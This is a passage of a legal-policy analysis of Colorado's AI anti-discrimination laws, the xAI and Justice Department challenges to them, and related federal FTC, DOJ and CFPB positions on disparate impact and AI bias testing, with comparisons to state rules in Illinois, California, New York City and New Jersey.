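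The Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two alternative standards for how much an AI output must matter to a decision before the law applies. Under the first, an output would fall outside the law only if its effect on the decision was trifling or incidental. Under the second, it could also fall outside the law if other information played a significantly larger role. Both standards presume that an output materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the output and the result was consistent with it.

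If the Denver screener gives an applicant a low score and a recruiter rejects her, the law would presumptively apply. Under the second standard, the company could rebut the presumption with evidence that the recruiter had studied her full application, understood the job and had authority to interview her anyway. A revised draft of October 6 adopted this standard, which is more favorable to business.

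The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, still objected. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued that the presumption would cover a recruiter who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software, and called this a confusion of correlation with causation. That is a fair description, but a company can rebut the presumption and is much better placed than the applicant to show what its recruiter read.

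The revised draft would also require companies to name the sources of an applicant's data, including individual data brokers, schools and former employers. The Chamber wanted companies to disclose only the categories of sources. These disputes are about paperwork, whereas the federal complaint concerned pressure to change outcomes by race. One of the questions Weiser put to the public in his notice is closer to that subject. He asked whether developers should have to disclose any testing they have done and its results, or admit that they have done none. Such a rule could restore part of what SB24-205 required, though it would not require developers to act on the results.

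Weiser's office scheduled the public hearing for October 26, which was also the deadline for written comments unless the hearing ran longer. EPIC, a privacy group, testified that day and joined two other consumer organizations in asking for stronger rules. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology, banking and other business groups wanted changes and more time to comply. The Chamber asked the office to give companies at least twelve months to comply after the rules became final. Weiser's office offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, and Crenshaw complained that this promise would not bind future decisions. Companies already have a grace period of uncertain length because Chung's order binds the office.

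The act appears to contain a numbering error that could matter if a company later challenges the rules. The legislature meant some rulemaking powers to take effect as soon as Polis signed the act. It listed the two powers that concern explanations and consumer rights, and then section 6-1-1706(6), which is about adding parties to lawsuits. The general power to make rules and the power to clarify "materially influence" are in 6-1-1706(5), so they would not take effect until January 1. This may be why Weiser's notice also relies on the rulemaking section of SB24-205, which is still on the books.

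As of late November, there were no reports that Weiser had adopted final rules, so xAI's 28-day filing period does not seem to have started. If he adopts them on the last permitted day, January 1, xAI will have until January 29 to file. The court would then need time to hear both sides and rule, and the protection would last another 14 days. SB26-189 will therefore probably go unenforced for at least its first weeks, and possibly for months.

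In mid-November the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing, with no relief granted. The only activity on the docket after April 27 was a lawyer's withdrawal on October 2. Weiser has not answered either complaint.

### What the plaintiffs could still challenge

Federal courts may decide only live disputes, and a case becomes moot when a ruling could no longer give the plaintiff any effective relief. Repealing a law usually makes a request to block it moot. In New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. City of New York (2020), gun owners challenged a city rule against taking handguns to ranges and second homes outside the city. The city and state changed the law after the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, and the Court held that the request to block the old rule was moot.

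A case survives repeal, however, if the government plans to restore the law after the case is dismissed. Colorado has given no sign that it wants to restore SB24-205. A case also survives if the replacement law does the same kind of harm. Jacksonville, Florida, once reserved 10% of its contract spending for minority-owned businesses. While a contractors' association was challenging the program in the Supreme Court, the city replaced it with a narrower one for businesses owned by women and Black people. The Court let the case continue in 1993 because the new program disadvantaged the contractors "in the same fundamental way", even if to a lesser degree.

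The United States would need to rely on the Jacksonville decision, but the new program in that case still contained racial preferences, while SB26-189 has no diversity exemption. After January 1, a ruling on Count Two would therefore concern a clause that no longer exists. SB26-189 also drops the duty to prevent disparate impact, which Count One attacked. Until January 1, the government can argue that SB24-205 is technically in force, but that argument is weak while nobody may enforce the law.

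The government's best remaining target is the provision that makes developers liable under existing anti-discrimination law. To the extent that Colorado law forbids unjustified disparate impact, the United States could argue that software vendors now face the same pressure to balance results by race. But that pressure would come from the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act and similar laws, which neither complaint challenges. The argument would also attack ordinary disparate-impact liability directly, which the narrower version of Count One avoids, because nothing specific to Colorado's AI law would distinguish that liability from liability under Title VII.

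xAI has more left. Its compelled-speech claim could continue in reduced form, because developers must still describe their systems' data, limitations and risks to customers. The company would probably say that the new law harms it in the same way as the old one, only less. But the documents no longer have to cover tests for discrimination, and xAI's main objection was that Colorado was forcing it to speak on a controversial subject. A list of a product's known limitations is much closer to an ordinary safety label.

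xAI would also have to show again that the law covers Grok, and that has become harder. In April it gave three examples of high-stakes uses. SB26-189 excludes fraud prevention, which covers the mortgage brokers, and it exempts most health care providers and the firms that serve them, which covers most of the doctors. Tools that only summarize information for human review are also outside the law. That leaves résumé screening, and a developer owes documentation only if it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the system for such decisions. A chatbot maker can usually escape the law altogether by not promoting its product for consequential decisions and by forbidding that use in its terms. xAI's business terms did not expressly do so in April, but it could change them.

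The equal protection claim, which was mostly about the diversity exemption, is the hardest for xAI to save. The company can hardly object to the legislature's decision to rely on existing statutes, since xAI itself called those statutes sufficient in April.

If xAI dropped its equal protection claim from an amended complaint, the United States would be in an awkward position, because its right to intervene depended on that claim. In Town of Chester v. Laroe Estates (2017), the Supreme Court held that an intervenor seeking different relief from the original plaintiff must show its own standing. The Justice Department could also amend its complaint, since Weiser has not answered it, but it would need a current equal protection violation to allege.

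A claim for damages can keep a case from becoming moot after a repeal, but neither plaintiff made one. xAI did ask for legal costs, though a claim for fees cannot prevent mootness. In Lackey v. Stinnie (2025), the Supreme Court denied fees even to Virginia drivers who had won a preliminary injunction before the state repealed the law they were challenging, whereas xAI has won only a stay that its opponent agreed to.

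The plaintiffs could also drop the case, or xAI could let the 28 days pass without filing its motion. Chung's order does not provide for that. The ban on enforcement ends 14 days after a ruling on the motion, so if xAI never files it, the attorney general will have to ask the court to lift the ban.

### The next attorney general

That request would probably come from Weiser's successor. Weiser's term ends on January 12, 2027, and xAI's deadline will fall after that unless he adopts the rules by December 15. Because xAI and the United States sued Weiser in his official capacity, his successor will automatically replace him as the defendant under Rule 25(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, and nobody will have to file a new lawsuit.

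A change of officeholder can undermine a case. In Spomer v. Littleton (1974), Black residents of Cairo, Illinois, had accused a local prosecutor of deliberately refusing to pursue crimes against them. He lost an election, and the Supreme Court sent the case back to determine whether the residents had any dispute with his successor. The complaints against Colorado concern the text of a statute, so they do not depend in the same way on who enforces it.

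The new attorney general will inherit Chung's order but will not be bound by Weiser's promise to concentrate on egregious violations. He or she could defend SB26-189 in full, negotiate with the plaintiffs, or rewrite the rules through another round of notice and comment. The simplest first step would be to ask Domenico to dismiss the challenge to SB24-205 as moot, which he could do without deciding whether the law compelled or authorized discrimination.

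## The same argument and other anti-discrimination rules for AI since April 2026

On July 1, 2026, seven weeks after Governor Polis signed the replacement for SB24-205, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) became the second federal agency to oppose the old law. The FTC, which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, proposed a statement that would treat some efforts to comply with laws like SB24-205 as deceiving consumers. President Trump had ordered such a statement in December 2025, and the FTC missed its March deadline, as Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* notes.

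### Bias mitigation as consumer deception

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive" conduct. The FTC reasons that customers expect an AI system to pursue the goal they give it, so a company misleads them if it secretly steers the output toward another goal. According to the agency's summary, reposted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), this holds even if the company is trying to obey a state law. The FTC's announcement (2026) adds that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with the federal scheme, meaning federal law overrides it even though Congress never said so.

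Suppose the vendor in the Denver example advertises its screener as the best available predictor of job performance, but has added a constraint that evens out interview rates between men and women without disclosing it. The logistics company could fairly complain that it did not get what it paid for. If the vendor had only removed an input that did not help predict performance, the advertisement would still be true.

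An equal protection claim requires that a government treated people unequally, while the FTC's theory requires only that a customer was misled. The FTC's theory therefore applies equally to age, disability or any other ground, and a company can avoid liability by telling customers what its model aims for. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes prominent, persistent disclosures as a way to satisfy both the FTC and Colorado. This complicates the preemption argument, because a company that can obey both laws by adding a disclosure faces no obvious conflict between them. A policy statement also lacks the force of a statute or regulation.

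A footnote in the FTC's proposal suggests that SB26-189, the replacement law, raises many of the same concerns, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*. But the remaining pressure on developers under SB26-189 comes mainly from ordinary anti-discrimination statutes, so the FTC's objection would apply to those statutes too.

Civil rights and consumer groups asked the FTC to drop the proposal. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other organizations made that request in *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026). The ACLU's *AI Policy Statement; Matter No. P264200* (2026) compares state AI laws to long-standing protections against discrimination. EPIC (2026) objected that the FTC was threatening companies for obeying state laws that only Congress could override. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argued that the First Amendment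 bars a federal agency from deciding which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that requiring disclaimers would make the problem worse.

The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* accuses the FTC of claiming that any attempt to reduce bias makes a system less accurate. That overstates the proposal, which is about undisclosed steering, but the two sides do disagree about how often fairness and accuracy conflict. Beaudet, writing for the industry group Digital Chamber, gives the example of facial recognition, which developers have to fine-tune to work on both black and white faces. The International Center for Law & Economics was more sympathetic, agreeing that the FTC Act generally covers AI providers, but it wanted substantial revisions.

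Comments closed on July 31. The FTC does not appear to have issued a final version since then.

### The Justice Department turns to Title VII

The closest federal repetition of the Colorado complaint's argument came on June 9 from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the executive branch on the law. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), had asked the office whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are constitutional as her agency interprets them. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that, under that interpretation, they are unconstitutional.

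Its argument closely follows Count One. The office reasoned that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than others, so employers who fear lawsuits will make decisions by race to avoid them. It concluded that disparate-impact liability "structurally compels the very racial discrimination that the Constitution forbids" unless courts narrowly limit it.

The office also adopted the broadest version of the theory, that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. It cited Callais and Justice Alito's dissent in the Thomas Jefferson High School case. But Callais was about a district that Louisiana had drawn by race, and a dissent is not binding.

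Even so, the office did not ask anyone to strike down Title VII. It proposed to save the statute with three limits:

- An employer would have to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and diploma requirements would be presumed job-related.
- A worker would have to prove that the specific practice caused the gap between groups.
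- A worker who proposes an alternative would have to prove that it is equally effective, with cost taken into account. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer would win.

Under these limits, the woman the Denver screener rejected would probably lose. The logistics company could say that unbroken employment plausibly suggests reliability, and it would not need a study showing that the screener's scores predict performance. The EEOC asks for such studies in its guidelines, and the office complained that one common type of study has 34 "essential" documentation requirements.

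The first limit is hard to reconcile with the 1991 Act, in which Congress said it was codifying "business necessity" as the Supreme Court had used the term before *Wards Cove*. A rule that presumes diploma requirements are job-related also comes close to reversing *Griggs*, where the Court rejected a diploma requirement.

Under the third limit, the office still expects an employer to adopt an equally good practice that has less disparate impact, and treats a refusal as evidence of bad intent. But the office had just said that switching practices to reduce disparate impact is discrimination.

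Colorado can make some use of the opinion. The department asked a court to strike down SB24-205, but six weeks later it chose to save Title VII by reading it narrowly. Colorado could ask for the word "unlawful" in its own statute to be read narrowly too. The office also declined to extend its reasoning to age, which supports the view that Count One is weaker for some of the characteristics in Colorado's law.

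The opinion also makes an argument similar to Count Two. EEOC regulations encourage employers to adopt "goals and timetables" that take account of race or sex when their own analysis shows an adverse impact. The office called this unconstitutional because the government was endorsing racial preferences without evidence of specific past discrimination and with no end date. It added that there is no "diversity" exception to the ban on intentional discrimination. Unlike Colorado's exemption, however, those regulations openly invite employers to consider race in their decisions.

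### Lending and the FTC's own cases

Federal officials applied similar reasoning to credit. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalized a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorize disparate-impact liability, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. On June 12, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026) reached the same conclusion, partly to avoid "serious constitutional concerns".

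The bureau also restricted special purpose credit programs, which let lenders extend credit to disadvantaged groups on terms others cannot get. Congress permitted these programs in the act itself, and they resemble what the United States says Colorado's exemption allowed. If a state denies equal protection by exempting such preferences from a ban on discrimination, the federal statute could be challenged on similar grounds.

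On August 7, the FTC announced that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims. The agency wrote in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* that a business has "only one reliable way" to protect itself, which is "affirmative racial balancing". The complaint against Colorado makes nearly the same argument. Both have the same weakness, because balancing approvals by race is itself disparate treatment.

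The FTC also criticized methods that companies use to measure gaps. It listed the four-fifths rule among "suspect methodologies" and objected to estimating race from surnames and addresses. Without such estimates, most lenders could not check for racial gaps.

Unlike the July proposal, the August statement says in a footnote that it does not preempt state law. The footnote applies only to that statement and does not withdraw the earlier preemption argument.

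These are all executive branch positions that did not need a judge's approval. The June 9 opinion does not bind courts (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). In credit cases, courts had mostly accepted disparate-impact claims. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in 2024 that every district and appellate court to face the question had done so, according to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

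### Four rules still in force

The American Conservative's *Democrats Weaponize AI Regulation to Push DEI*, which supports the federal position, groups Colorado's law with measures in New York City, Illinois and California. It describes algorithmic discrimination as a failure to match "demographic ratios the state finds politically congenial". It also quotes Polis, who said in an interview that he generally agreed with the White House's plan to preempt state AI laws.

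None of those measures sets a ratio, and neither did SB24-205. They differ in what they demand of employers, as do the rules that New Jersey adopted in December 2025:

| Rule | Liability for unequal effects | Measuring gaps | Exposure to the federal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Human Rights Act, AI amendment | Yes | Not required | First claim |
| California employment regulations | Yes, subject to defenses | Useful as evidence | First claim, in its broad form |
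| New York City Local Law 144 | No | Yearly audit required | First claim, weakly |
| New Jersey disparate-impact rules | Yes, unless justified | Not required | First claim, in its broad form |

**Illinois.** An Illinois amendment in force since January 1, 2026 forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating on a protected ground. It does not mention business necessity or less discriminatory alternatives. It also lacks the word "unlawful", which limits Colorado's law, though a court could find the same limit in "discrimination". Workers can bring claims themselves, which adds to the pressure on employers. Illinois therefore seems the most vulnerable of the four to the argument that a state has left out federal law's safeguards.

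The amendment also bans using zip codes as a proxy for a protected class, regardless of which race this harms, so it would cover the hiring tool in the federal complaint's example.

California's rules, in force since October 2025, apply the state's existing employment discrimination law to automated systems and keep that law's defenses, including business necessity. The American Conservative omits those defenses. The United States would need the broad form of Count One to defeat the rules, and that form would also threaten Title VII.

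California does not require employers to test for bias, but a court may consider whether an employer tested, what it found and how it responded. This gives employers a reason to measure results by race and act on them. The D.C. Circuit objected to a similar incentive in its 2001 broadcasting decision, though that case involved reports to a regulator, while California's rule concerns evidence in a discrimination case.

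New York City requires an independent audit of certain automated hiring tools within the year before their use. The auditor calculates the ratio used in the four-fifths rule, and the employer publishes a summary of the audit. An employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.50 could publish that result and keep using the tool without violating this law, though doing so might violate others.

Count One is hard to apply to the audit law because the law doesn't penalize unequal results. The United States could argue that employers will feel pressure to balance by race to avoid embarrassing figures, but that pressure is weaker than liability. A compelled speech claim, like the one xAI brought against Colorado's disclosure duties, fits the audit law better.

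**New Jersey's** rules interpret the state's general anti-discrimination law. They aren't limited to AI, and they cover housing, lending and other fields as well as employment. A company can defend a practice by showing that it is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest, unless a less discriminatory alternative exists. This test closely resembles the federal fair housing test that the Supreme Court discussed in *Inclusive Communities*, so it would be difficult to challenge New Jersey's rules without also challenging federal law.

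The argument in Count Two has little basis against any of the four, because the provisions in Illinois, California and New York City contain no diversity exemption for AI, and New Jersey's rules do not appear to either.

### A free speech case in Minnesota

The department has also opposed a state AI law without raising equal protection. Minnesota's House File 1606 bars the owners of websites, apps and software from letting users create fake nude images of real people with AI, and sets penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI sued Attorney General Keith Ellison on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment.

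On August 18 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest arguing that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law and warning that heavy state regulation could slow the AI industry (Constantin, 2026, *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*). The department took no position on whether the judge should block the law.

The department played a smaller part in the Minnesota case than in the Colorado one, where it became a party. xAI brought only a free speech claim in Minnesota, so the department had no similar right to intervene.

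Judge Donovan Frank denied xAI a preliminary injunction on September 4. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026), he faulted xAI for waiting about three months after the law passed to sue, and found no irreparable harm. He did not discuss whether the company was likely to win its free speech claim. xAI appealed the same day.

### Advice on bias testing

Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the June 9 opinion left employers unsure whether to keep testing their hiring tools for disparate impact. The office repeated the department's earlier complaint that employers have to examine race just to learn whether they have a gap. Yet it still accepts statistics, which someone has to compile, as evidence of intentional discrimination.

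Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate-Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* (2026) advises employers to keep documenting the business necessity of their screening practices, because applicants can still sue. Sullivan & Cromwell recommends reviewing validation studies, voluntary affirmative-action plans and any policy that uses race or sex in employment decisions. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that the EEOC withdrew two documents nearly forty years old on June 30, and that former agency leaders have called the Justice Department's opinion a risk to employers.

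An employer that stops testing takes a legal risk. Title VII protects employers that rely in good faith on a written interpretation by the EEOC, but this opinion came from the Justice Department. In California, a court may also count a lack of test results against an employer.

The FTC's proposal also creates legal risk for developers in how they advertise. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) warns that the agency could find deception even where a company's hidden goal was to comply with anti-discrimination law. A vendor that adds a fairness constraint would therefore be safer disclosing it to customers, but the disclosure could help a rejected applicant prove that the vendor considered race. A vendor that tests its screener, removes inputs it cannot justify and records its job-related reasons has less to disclose and a better defense in most courts. It could still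 be liable under the Justice Department's broadest theory if it removed an input because of a racial gap in results.
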